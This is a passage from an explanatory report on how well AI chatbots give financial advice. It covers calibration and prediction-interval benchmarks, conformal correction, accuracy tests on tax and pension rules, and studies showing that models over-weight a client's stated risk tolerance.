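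Evidence from human advisers supports both sides. In 2016 the US Department of Labor extended a fiduciary duty to more people who advise on retirement savings, and a court struck the rule down two years later. In a Deloitte study for the trade body SIFMA, about half of the participating firms had limited or ended brokerage advice for retirement accounts to comply. SIFMA opposed the rule, but the firms did make these changes. On the other side, *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) compared annuity sales in neighbouring US counties where state law did or didn't impose the duty on brokers. The duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point, mainly by restraining bad advice rather than by raising costs and driving firms out.

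A fiduciary duty combines loyalty and care, and lawmakers could impose one without the other. A duty of loyalty would barely constrain a developer that nobody pays to influence its answers. It would matter more as developers look for other income, and Mills expects referral fees and paid placement to blur the boundary with regulated business. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised that they would not influence its answers. A duty of loyalty would make that kind of promise enforceable, probably without ending any useful guidance.

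A duty of care is harder to apply to a free service, because its users pay nothing towards the cost of compensation. That cost depends on how often the model makes careless mistakes. Suppose that in a year, one user in 10,000 lost £50,000 through such a mistake, and the developer had to repay it. The average cost would be £5 per user per year, which a £20 monthly subscription could easily cover. If the rate were one user in 100, the cost would be £500 per user, and the developer would almost certainly stop answering financial questions.

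## How well do AI models know when they may be wrong about money?

A chatbot's mistakes would do less harm if its confidence dropped whenever it was likely to be wrong, because clients could check those answers and rely on the rest. The evidence suggests this happens only partly. Models tend to give wider ranges for numbers that are harder to forecast, but the actual figures still fall outside those ranges too often. Testers have found many errors in chatbots' answers about tax, pensions and debt, but the two tests described below did not report how confident the models were when they were wrong.

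### Getting a confidence estimate from a model

The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it. When a chatbot says how much of a saver's deposit the UK compensation scheme protects, the saver can ask how sure it is, and it might answer "95%". The model generates that figure the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the figure may not match how often the model is right. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *QuantSightBench* that earlier studies repeatedly found models giving high confidence to wrong answers. One of those studies, by Xiong and colleagues (2024), found that most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five.

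Another method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Suppose ten fresh conversations give a protection limit of £120,000 seven times and £85,000 three times. The estimated confidence in £120,000 is then 70%. Longer answers rarely match word for word, so researchers group those with the same meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups, called semantic entropy. Here it is 0.88 bits, and it would be zero if all ten answers agreed.

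Sampling fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. If its training data ended before the limit rose in December 2025, it may answer £85,000 ten times out of ten, and the wrong answer will look certain. Agreement can also be misleading for forecasts, because the café may still fail even if a chatbot gives it a 60% chance of success in every conversation.

Researchers can also read the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Anyone with access to these probabilities can compare, for example, those for "120" and "85". This method needs only one answer from the model and doesn't depend on how confident the model says it is.

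However, token probabilities apply to wording, so "£120,000" and "£120k" split the probability of a single answer between them. A model that has reasoned its way to £85,000 will also give that figure a probability close to 100%, even if the reasoning was bad. Training a model to be a helpful assistant can make these probabilities less reliable too. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's token probabilities closely matched its results on a multiple-choice exam before this training, but much less closely afterwards. Token probabilities can also be hard to obtain. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) could get enough of them from only one of the three commercial models they tested.

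None of these methods compares the answer with the current rules, so an official website is a better check for a tax rate or a deposit limit. Nobody can look up next year's stock-market return, so testers have to compare forecasts with later results.

### Prediction intervals that miss too often

Qin and Andriushchenko made this comparison in April 2026 for 11 models and 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as how far silver supply would fall short of demand in 2025 (117.6 million ounces). They drew the questions from news articles and chose ones that would resolve between September 2025 and January 2026, after every model's training data ended. In the main test, each model could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% prediction interval.

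None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, at 61.5%. The best model therefore missed about twice as often as it should have, and the worst nearly four times as often.

Coverage was lower for large quantities. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000, and several covered less than half of the answers above 100,000. This matters for financial advice because house prices and many pension pots are above £100,000. But the size of a number depends on its unit, since £300,000 is also £0.3 million. The questions with large answers may also have been harder to forecast for other reasons.

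All the models adjusted somewhat to difficulty, tending to give wider intervals when their central estimates were further from the truth. Coverage fell from about 86% on questions where a model searched once to 65% where it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because models search more when a question is hard, not because searching makes forecasts worse. If so, an AI adviser that has to keep searching for information about a café should probably give a wider range for the café's profit.

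Extra reasoning helped most of the models that the researchers tested at different reasoning settings. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at the lowest setting to 73% at the highest, although GPT-5.1 did best at the middle one.

Some of the questions may have been too easy. Two of the paper's three examples had answers that were public before September 2025. One asks how much climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide each year by 2035, a figure governments settled in November 2024, and the other asks for the death toll of an air crash in June 2025. A model could find or remember such answers without forecasting anything. If the benchmark contains many questions like these, coverage on real forecasts could be even lower than the results suggest.

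Newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best coverage today is probably higher than 79%. To confirm that, testers need new questions about events that haven't happened yet, because a newer model may have learned the answers to the original 1,000 questions in training.

### Scoring an interval

Coverage ignores the width of an interval, so researchers also use the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972:

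$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - y)\,\mathbb{1}(y < l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y - u)\,\mathbb{1}(y > u)$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper ends of the interval, $y$ is the true value, and $\alpha$ is the share of misses that the stated confidence allows. Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it, so lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each point by which the interval misses adds 20 to the score.

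Suppose one adviser says that a fund will return between −5% and 15% next year, and another says between −20% and 30%, both with 90% confidence.

| 90% interval | Width | Score if the return is −12% | Score if the return is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% to 15% | 20 | 160 | 20 |
| −20% to 30% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the fund loses 12%, the result falls 7 points outside the narrow interval, which adds a penalty of 140 to the interval's width of 20. If the fund gains 8%, the narrow interval gets the better score because it is more precise and still contains the result.

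One year isn't enough to tell which adviser is better. If the wide interval never missed and the narrow one always missed by 7 points when it missed, the narrow one would have the better average score as long as it missed less than about 21% of the time. Over many forecasts, an adviser gets the best average score by giving the interval it really expects rather than exaggerating its confidence or doubt.

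Qin and Andriushchenko apply the formula to the logarithms of the numbers so that the questions with the largest answers don't dominate the average. GPT-5.1 did clearly better than GPT-5.4 on this measure because its intervals were more informative, even though its coverage was slightly lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide intervals but covered only 68% of the answers. Wider intervals would improve its coverage, but the model also needs better central estimates.

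### When 99% is no safer than 90%

Asking for a range that the adviser is 99% sure about, as a cautious client might, made almost no difference when Epstein and colleagues tested three small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their benchmark, FermiEval, uses rough estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten, about 10¹³ for the pennies. On 500 test questions, the models' 99% intervals contained the true answer only 65% of the time on average.

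The researchers also built intervals from the token probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They added up the probabilities of different powers of ten, starting with the most likely, until the total passed the target confidence. The table compares the coverage of these intervals with the coverage of intervals the model gave when asked directly.

| Stated confidence | Coverage when asked for an interval | Coverage using token probabilities |
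|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Using token probabilities brought coverage much closer to the target, but the interval score at the 90% level worsened by about 19%. The intervals contained the true answer more often but were probably wider than necessary.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only part of the range of answers that its own knowledge supports and leaves out the extremes, which they call a "perception tunnel". If each request reveals a different part of the range, the user can correct for this by asking many times. For a 90% interval, the user would take the 5th percentile of all the lower ends and the 95th percentile of all the upper ends. The researchers prove that this works if their theory is true. The theory fits the flat coverage in the table, but other explanations could too.

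These models were small and are now old, and estimating pennies isn't the same as forecasting a profit. Later models seem to respond better to requests for higher confidence. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, the models widened them as the target rose, but at every level the intervals contained the true value less often than the target.

### Correcting intervals with past results

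If an adviser's intervals have been too narrow in the past, someone can widen the next one by an amount that would have fixed the record. Conformal prediction is a way to calculate that amount. With 99 past forecasts of one-year returns, each with a 90% interval, it works like this:

1. Measure how far each actual return fell outside its interval. A return of −12% against an interval of −5% to 15% scores 7. A return inside the interval gets a negative score, based on its distance from the nearer end, so 8% scores −7.
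2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Pick the score in position $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where $n$ is the number of past forecasts and the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k$ is 0.9 × 100, which is 90.
4. Move both ends of the next interval outwards by that score. If the 90th score is 9 points, an interval of −5% to 15% becomes −14% to 24%. If the score is negative, the interval shrinks.

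Under one condition, the corrected intervals will contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average, however bad the original ones were. In FermiEval, the correction brought all three models very close to their stated coverage. Epstein and colleagues report that it also improved the average interval score by about 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level.

The condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the past cases and the new one carries no information, as with cards in a shuffled pack. Randomly chosen estimation questions meet this condition, but financial markets often don't. If an adviser's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in calm years, a correct 90% interval extends about 16 points either side of the central forecast. If a crisis doubles the size of the errors, the same interval covers only about 59% of outcomes,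 when clients may be losing a lot of money.

Gathering enough data is also a problem. The formula needs at least 9 past results to produce a finite 90% interval, and at least 99 for a 99% interval. For one-year returns that don't overlap, the 99% interval would require at least 99 years of results from the same adviser. Records from before 1930 would make the sample large enough, but the economy has changed so much since then that the condition would be even harder to defend.

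Like decision calibration, the method guarantees only an average across all cases. If four in five of an adviser's forecasts are about savings accounts and the rest are about shares, the adviser can reach 90% overall by covering 95% of the savings outcomes and only 70% of the share outcomes. Someone buying shares would then face a 30% chance of an outcome outside the forecast range, rather than the 10% they might expect from the overall figure. An adviser could calculate separate corrections for shares and savings, but each would need its own set of past results.

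In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version of conformal prediction that widens its intervals after a miss and narrows them slightly after a success. This keeps long-run coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, close to the target even when conditions change. The method could work well for a bank that forecasts prices every day. It would help much less with a single pension transfer, because it adjusts to a crisis only after some of its forecasts have missed.

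### A risk score that had no effect

Testing a model's numbers against results can also show that the numbers add nothing. *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (Mohanty, 2026) describes an example from August 2026. An OpenAI model labelled gpt-5.6-luna read up to 25 headlines for each trading day and rated, from 0 to 100, how important the news was for US shares. Mohanty tested whether the ratings could improve forecasts of the next day's risk for two large US share funds.

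For each of the two funds, Mohanty forecast whether the next day's move would be unusually large and how big the squared return would be. These four forecasts already used volatility indexes, which reflect how much movement option traders expect, and each gave the model's rating a weight. Mohanty set the weights using 250 days from 2022 and didn't allow negative ones, because important news shouldn't make the next day look safer.

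All four weights came out as zero. Changing a rating from 0 to 100 therefore had no effect on any forecast, and the 856 ratings Mohanty had already collected for 2023 to 2026, at a cost of $16.17, were useless for the test. When Mohanty later allowed negative weights, all four became negative, but the forecasts didn't improve. A simple count of the day's headlines improved one of the four forecasts but made two others worse.

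These ratings described the news, not the model's confidence in its own answer, so the result doesn't show whether the model was less confident when it was wrong. It also comes from a single study of two funds that tend to move together, with weights from one unusual year. But it is relevant to any firm that wants to show clients a risk score. The ratings looked informative because they ranged from 5 to 97 in the later period, yet they added nothing useful to public market data. Mohanty recommends checking early that a realistic change in the score changes the forecast by a meaningful amount. A firm should run this check before showing clients that an investment scores "73 out of 100" for risk.

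### Are finance professionals any better?

People with financial expertise are often badly overconfident too. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed more than 13,300 stock-market forecasts that US finance chiefs gave over about ten years. Each executive gave a low and a high estimate of the market's return over the next year, judging that there was a 1-in-10 chance of a return below the low estimate and a 1-in-10 chance of one above the high estimate. The actual return should therefore have fallen between the two about 80% of the time, but it did so only 36% of the time.

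The executives lowered the bottom of their ranges when markets were uncertain, but not by enough, and their ranges were least accurate then. Executives who were overconfident about the market also tended to be overconfident about their own companies.

Even the weakest model in QuantSightBench had better coverage than the executives, at 61.5% for a 90% interval compared with 36% for an 80% interval, but the questions were very different. The executives were forecasting share prices, which are hard to predict, in a decade that included two crashes. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was also forecasting the same return, so the 13,300 forecasts cover only about 40 results, many for overlapping years. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions at the same time. The study of executives still shows that a finance professional's confidence is a poor standard for judging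 an AI adviser.

### Errors on rules and facts

Testers can mark a chatbot's answers on tax and pension rules straight away. The largest recent test is Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms, put 121 questions to 18 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. It asked each question five times and assessed more than 10,000 answers. Randall (2026) reports the results in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. The headline figures exclude one retired model.

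| Models and questions | Answers marked wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models, all questions | 57% |
| All 17, easiest questions (general knowledge, no calculation) | 46% |
| All 17, hard questions (several tax rules and exact figures) | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, the best model | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, hard questions | 67% |
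| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst free model | 82% |

Some models failed 99% of the hard questions, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026).

Saturn marked an answer as a failure if it lacked any required figure, rule, warning or deadline, so the 57% failure rate includes answers that were incomplete but not false. About 18% of failures left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37% were incomplete in some other way. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures and outdated rules for 2.3%. Assuming each failed answer was counted once, about 3.5% of all answers failed because of an invented rule.

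Even a few such errors could be expensive. *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), 金融界's Chinese summary of the Financial Times' coverage, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly explained a pension tax rule, which could have cost a user £17,500, and that a model invented a rule allowing student borrowers to stop repaying if they move abroad. Omitting the deadline for accepting a pension transfer can be just as harmful.

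Saturn benefits commercially if people distrust general-purpose chatbots, and it chose the questions and the strict marking standard. Human advisers might also fail many questions under that standard. The differences between models are probably more reliable than the overall failure rate, because Saturn gave every model the same questions and marked the answers the same way. These differences suggest that people who use free chatbots, perhaps because they can't afford an adviser, get the least accurate answers.

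In a study published in the *Journal of Financial Planning* in June 2026, Chatterjee, Cude and Nicolini gave the same three scenarios to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity during one week in August 2025. According to Quartz (2026), the chatbots' recommendations for one family's emergency savings ranged from $19,500 to $37,500. Some chatbots also changed their advice when the researchers changed only the person's race or gender.

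That range doesn't show that any of the amounts was wrong. A common rule of thumb is to save three to six months of spending, which is $18,750 to $37,500 for a family that spends $6,250 a month. That covers the whole range of recommendations. The chatbots may have made different assumptions about the family's spending, or chosen different points within the rule. An adviser could make this clear by stating the rule and asking how secure the family's income is.

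The chatbots agreed much more about how much a retired couple could withdraw from their savings each year. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) reports that all seven recommended the traditional 4%, while Quartz reports that two suggested 5% for some couples. Close agreement isn't strong evidence that 4% is right for this couple, because the models probably learned the rule from the same kinds of text, so their answers aren't independent.

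Neither test's reported results include a measure of the models' confidence. Randall writes that Saturn found wrong answers as fluent and authoritative as correct ones, but that describes their tone. A model might sound equally sure of two answers but, if asked, give one a 90% chance of being right and the other 50%. Testers would have to record a confidence estimate for every answer and check whether the wrong answers received lower ones.

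Saturn asked every question five times, so it may already have the data for a partial check. If models tended to contradict themselves on the questions they got wrong, a developer could have its chatbot compare several answers before replying and warn the user when they differed. If models usually repeated the same wrong answer, comparing answers would make the mistake look more reliable, and the chatbot would need to check an official source instead.

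## What if the AI has misunderstood the client?

An adviser can estimate the café's chance of success correctly and still give bad advice, because the break-even probability depends on the client. Suppose the chance of success is 80%, and two people with £60,000 each ask whether to buy. One has logarithmic utility and a break-even probability of 72%, so buying is worth about £13,000 to them. The other is more cautious and has a break-even probability of 91%, so buying is as bad for them as losing £22,500 for certain. If the adviser underestimates how cautious the second client is, it will confidently recommend the wrong choice.

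Advisers rarely say how sure they are that they have understood the client. "I am 80% sure the café will succeed" tells the buyer about the café's prospects, but not how well the adviser understands the buyer. Tests of calibration and coverage don't measure that understanding either, because they compare forecasts with events. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had models choose between a safe and a risky asset after viewing images unrelated to the payoffs. Positive images raised the rate of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, but the models' stated probabilities hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values. A tester who checked only the probabilities would have missed the change in the models' choices.

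Some misunderstandings arise because clients leave things out. *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes research in which people were less willing to share information with a financial adviser if their trouble came from frivolous spending than if it came from a medical emergency. A café buyer embarrassed about credit card debt might not mention it, and the adviser would then underestimate how much a £50,000 loss would hurt.

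### Advice that depends mostly on one answer

Even if the client discloses everything, a model may use little of it. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested four OpenAI models on 1,000 invented clients. They varied age, income, savings, debt, stated risk tolerance and other characteristics almost independently to separate their effects. Each model divided each client's money among 20 products, such as stock funds, bonds and savings accounts. Ross and Lo then fitted a simpler statistical model to predict these allocations from the client profiles, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the predictions.

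They summarised the result with a measure of concentration:

$$FC = \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of characteristics and $s_j$ is the share of predictive weight that characteristic $j$ carries. The measure would be 0.1 if ten characteristics mattered equally and 1 if only one mattered. For GPT-4o's allocation to stocks, it was 0.78. Almost all of that (0.77) came from stated risk tolerance, which carried 88% of the weight.

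Ross and Lo estimate that risk tolerance carries 57% to 88% of the weight in most models, while income contributes very little. GPT-5.4 used the profiles more evenly. Risk tolerance carried 55% of the weight in its allocation to stocks, which contributes only 0.31 to the measure. Its allocation to cash depended most on the client's liquid assets. For stocks, risk tolerance carried 54% of the weight in the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and 69% in Nano, the smallest version.

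High concentration is sometimes appropriate. GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts depended mainly on whether the client was saving for education, which makes sense because one of the products was a US college savings plan. Risk tolerance should also strongly affect how much a client holds in stocks. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and judged that the models responded suitably to client characteristics.

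Ross and Lo argue that suitability depends on capacity for loss as well as willingness to take risk, and that the models focused almost entirely on willingness. They don't claim to know the right portfolio for any client. The same focus would be a serious fault in advice about the café, where a keen buyer could lose most of their savings.

A model's explanation is weak evidence that it used the client's details. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* reports that leading models gave nearly the same portfolio advice in 21 countries, although their explanations referred to local conditions. The models also did not account for the household's balance sheet, even when the prompt included it. To check whether their debts affected the advice, a client could ask again in a new conversation with a different debt figure and see whether the recommendation changes.

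Searching the web didn't reliably fix this. When Ross and Lo required GPT-4o to search before answering, risk tolerance's share of the weight fell from 82% to 42% for cash, but only from 88% to 81% for stocks. For GPT-5.4 Mini's stock allocation, the share rose from 54% to about 63%. Searching improved diversification, but it also led three of the four models to give different clients more similar portfolios. The models were told to look up interest rates, market performance and economic conditions, which could reduce knowledge uncertainty but couldn't reveal how a particular client would cope with a loss.

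### The same client gives different answers

Relying on stated risk tolerance is less safe because people often change their answers. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, looked at a US survey that asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers from no risk to substantial risk. Among the 3,712 households where the same person replied both times, 41% chose a different answer, and 7.5% moved by two or more steps. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.47.

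The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some people probably changed their minds for good reason. But a smaller study in Berlin found similar instability over six months without a crisis. Its 109 participants rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and about a third changed their rating by two points or more.

In October 2026, Bakshi and colleagues tested how such changes affect AI advice. They wrote two profiles for each of 800 households from the US survey, with the same age, education, income, wealth and financial assets. The only difference was the risk answer, which came from 2007 in one profile and 2009 in the other. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral recommended what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks.

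When the answer had changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models can't explain the difference. Across all 800 households, including those that gave the same answer twice, the recommendation moved by 10 to 16 points on average. For one profile in the audit, a 46-year-old with $37,000 in financial assets, a 30-point change would move about $11,000 into or out of stocks.

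Instructing the models to act as fiduciaries in the client's best interest made little difference. In another test that used the 0-to-10 scale, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for all 100 clients who answered 0, whatever their age or wealth.

Younger clients received the least stable advice. The recommendation moved by an average of 20 points for people under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 or over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also limited the stock holdings they recommended to older clients, which left less room for movement. Less wealthy households also saw larger swings, but Bakshi and colleagues could not detect a separate effect of wealth after accounting for age, income and education.

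A client who asks once and is told to put 60% in stocks can't see that the adviser might have recommended 30% if they had picked the next statement down. A company that tests its adviser on a fixed set of invented clients won't see this either, because each client gives only one answer. The wording of a request can also matter. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) attributes two-thirds of the difference between GPT-5.2's recommended stock holdings for men and women to differences in the prompts they wrote.

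### Are human advisers steadier?

Human advisers appear to react less strongly than language models to stated risk tolerance. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Rumpf, Haliassos, Kosyakova and Otter, which found that a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as advice from people, whether or not they were professional advisers.

In an earlier study, *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024), the same four researchers asked more than 400 independent financial advisers and 450 lay people in Germany how much invented clients should put into risky assets. Both groups recommended less risk for clients who said they were more averse to it, and also considered income, debt, age and investing experience. When asked which details were relevant, slightly more advisers chose age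 (75%) and income (71%) than risk tolerance (69%).

Human advice isn't better just because it is less sensitive to changes in a client's answer. Advisers who took more risk with their own money also recommended more risk to others. Rumpf and colleagues cite a Canadian study by Foerster and others, in which differences between advisers explained one and a half times as much of the variation in advice as all the client characteristics together. If an adviser gives everyone much the same portfolio, the advice is steady only because it depends so little on the client. A good adviser should ignore accidental changes in a client's answer but respond to real ones.

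### How much should one answer count?

Statisticians have a standard way to discount an unreliable measurement. Treat the client's answer, $x$, as their true attitude, $t$, plus random noise. The client's other details, such as age and wealth, also give some indication of their attitude, so the best estimate combines the two:

$$\hat{t} = m + \lambda\,(x - m), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\rho - R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

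Here $m$ is the answer that the client's other details predict, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the difference between the actual answer and that prediction. The reliability, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences in attitude, and $R^2$ is the share that the other details predict. The denominator is the share that those details leave unexplained, and the numerator is the part of that unexplained share that reflects attitude rather than noise.

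In the US survey, $\rho$ was 0.47 and $R^2$ was 0.21, so $\lambda$ is 0.26 divided by 0.79, or 0.33. We can number the four answers from 1 for no risk to 4 for substantial risk. If a client's details predict an answer of 2 but the client chooses 3, the best estimate of their attitude is 2.33. A one-step change in the answer should therefore count as about a third of a step in attitude. An adviser that would move its recommendation by 28 points for a real one-step change in attitude should move it by about 9 points for a one-step change in the answer.

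Bakshi and colleagues make five assumptions when they apply this correction to the models:

- The noise is unrelated to the client's true attitude.
- The noise is also unrelated to the client's other details.
- The correlation between repeated answers measures reliability, so real changes in attitude between the interviews don't distort it.
- Each step in the answer changes the recommendation by the same amount.
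- When a model is told that the answer is very reliable, its response shows how it would treat the client's true attitude.

The value of $\lambda$ depends only on the assumptions about noise and repeated answers. The crisis makes the assumption about repeated answers doubtful, because someone who lost their job in 2008 may have had less appetite for risk in 2009. If real changes lowered the correlation, the answer's reliability is higher than 0.47. With a reliability of 0.57, the figure from the six-month retests in Berlin and Basel combined, $\lambda$ rises to 0.46. With a reliability of 0.8, higher than any single-question result Bakshi and colleagues know of, $\lambda$ is 0.75.

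They tested the last assumption by telling the models that almost everyone gives the same answer when asked again. If the models had already been discounting the answer, this should have made them respond to it more strongly. Five models barely changed, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and especially Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded more strongly. With these responses as the reference, the models' recommendations moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as the formula justifies. At a reliability of 0.8, six models' recommendations still moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as the formula justifies, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's moved by about the right amount.

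A model might have ignored the message and kept discounting the answer, in which case these ratios are too high. The evidence that the models' advice is unstable, which Bakshi and colleagues measured directly, is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how much of that instability is excessive. The formula also shows only how much a model's advice should move, given the model's own view of how attitude should affect investments, and can't determine the right portfolio.

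### Warning the model or asking the client

A developer could try to fix the problem by adding a sentence to the prompt. When Bakshi and colleagues told the models that the risk answer was unreliable and that about four in ten people choose a different statement two years later, the average movement fell by 4 to 9 points for six of the seven models.

But the warning also changed the advice for clients who had been clear about what they wanted. Among people who said they were unwilling to take any financial risk, the average recommendation rose from 4% to 22% in stocks. For the two groups most willing to take risk, it fell by 6 to 8 percentage points. The models moved everyone towards a generic middle allocation and relied more heavily on age, whereas the formula would have moved each client towards what their own details predicted.

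Asking clients more questions helped little. The researchers added answers from participants in the Berlin and Basel studies about how likely they would be to invest in a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. The recommendations then moved less when the risk rating changed, but they also differed less from client to client, so most models were no better at distinguishing between clients. The average recommendation fell by 6 to 12 points. A developer who looked only for lower risk could mistake this caution for suitability, which King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* warns against.

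These questions asked about particular products, so they weren't repeated measurements of the same attitude. A questionnaire that measured one attitude with several questions might do better. By a standard formula, averaging three equally good questions would raise reliability from 0.47 to 0.73. The client's other details would also predict the average better than they predict a single answer. Allowing for that, $\lambda$ would be about 0.6, nearly twice its value for one question. Bakshi and colleagues did not test this on the models.

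Asking the client worked much better. For 200 households, the researchers gave the models a previous risk answer and a new answer one step away from it. The adviser then asked which statement was right and whether any change was deliberate. In one script, the client said they had misunderstood the statements and their previous answer still applied, while in another they said they had changed their mind. The table shows how far the recommended percentage of stocks moved on average, compared with the recommendation for a client whose answer hadn't changed.

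| Approach | Movement after a mistaken answer | Movement after a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Advise immediately | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| Warn the model that the answer is unreliable | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| Ask the client first | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

The warning roughly halved the model's response to both mistakes and real changes, because the model still could not tell them apart. The client's reply supplied the information it needed to do so. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so the benefit came from the information rather than from holding a conversation.

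This was a best case, because the researchers supplied the question and wrote every reply to be clear. The question let clients say they were unsure, but none of the scripted clients did. Real clients may often be unsure, especially if they have never lost much money. Reminding people of their previous answer could also encourage them to stick to it, which would make their answers more consistent but not more accurate. A model might also fail to ask at the right time, although *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could draw out clients' preferences about as well as human advisers.

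A first-time chatbot user has no previous answer to compare with the current one. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that an adviser should also ask when an answer conflicts with the client's circumstances. A person who says they want to avoid risk but plans to put 83% of their savings into a café gives the adviser an obvious reason to check.

### When does a correction override the client?

Suppose the 46-year-old with $37,000 says they don't want to take any financial risk. Raising their recommended stock holding from 4% to 22% would put about $8,100 in stocks instead of $1,500. This may be a useful correction if they misread the question, but it overrides them if they meant what they said, and the adviser can't tell which from a single answer.

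The statistical argument for a correction is that it reduces errors on average. If many people who choose the most cautious statement would choose a less cautious one next time, moving all their answers towards the middle might bring the typical recommendation closer to what clients want. But people whose caution is real and stable would get riskier recommendations than they want. They would have no reason to suspect this, because the adviser would present the advice as based on their own answer.

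Bakshi and colleagues argue that clients should state their own willingness to take risk, while age, income and wealth bear on their capacity to take it. This sensible division gives an adviser different grounds for disagreeing with cautious and adventurous clients. The adviser can tell a cautious client that avoiding stocks may leave them with less in retirement, and then follow their preference. If an adventurous client can't afford the loss, the adviser can refuse to recommend the investment, as UK suitability rules would require of a licensed firm. The client can still invest, knowing why the adviser disagreed.

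An adviser can legitimately give less weight to a client's answer if the client knows about it. It could say that it treated the answer as approximate because people often change it, show what it would have recommended had it taken the answer at face value, and let the client choose. Bakshi and colleagues recommend that firms make any such adjustment in a separate calculation that people can check, rather than through a warning in the prompt. They also suggest that a suitability assessment include how much the recommendation would change if the client answered again. Their main audit and its checks cost about $98 in model fees, so expense is a poor reason not to test for this.

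For the café buyer with £60,000, the advice can depend on their attitude to risk, because a 60% chance of success is enough for some buyers and too low for others. If the buyer says they are comfortable with risk, the adviser should ask how they would manage with only £10,000 left. The reply may show that they have a secure job and a good pension, or that they had never pictured losing the money. If the chance of success were only 30%, the adviser could skip the question, because even a buyer who cares only about expected value should not buy.

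## How far do people follow AI advice about money?

Bad advice can harm the café buyer, and a well-worded doubt can help them, only if they act on it. In recent experiments, people usually moved part of the way towards an AI's financial advice. When researchers instructed a chatbot to recommend the worse of two funds, it swayed people at least as much as when it recommended the better one.

### Wrong prompts and missing ones

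Researchers first studied this problem in aircraft cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked 80 students to fly a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Those with the aid responded much less reliably than those with only the flight instruments, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe two resulting errors in *Automation Bias*. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, and an omission error is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. In one simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

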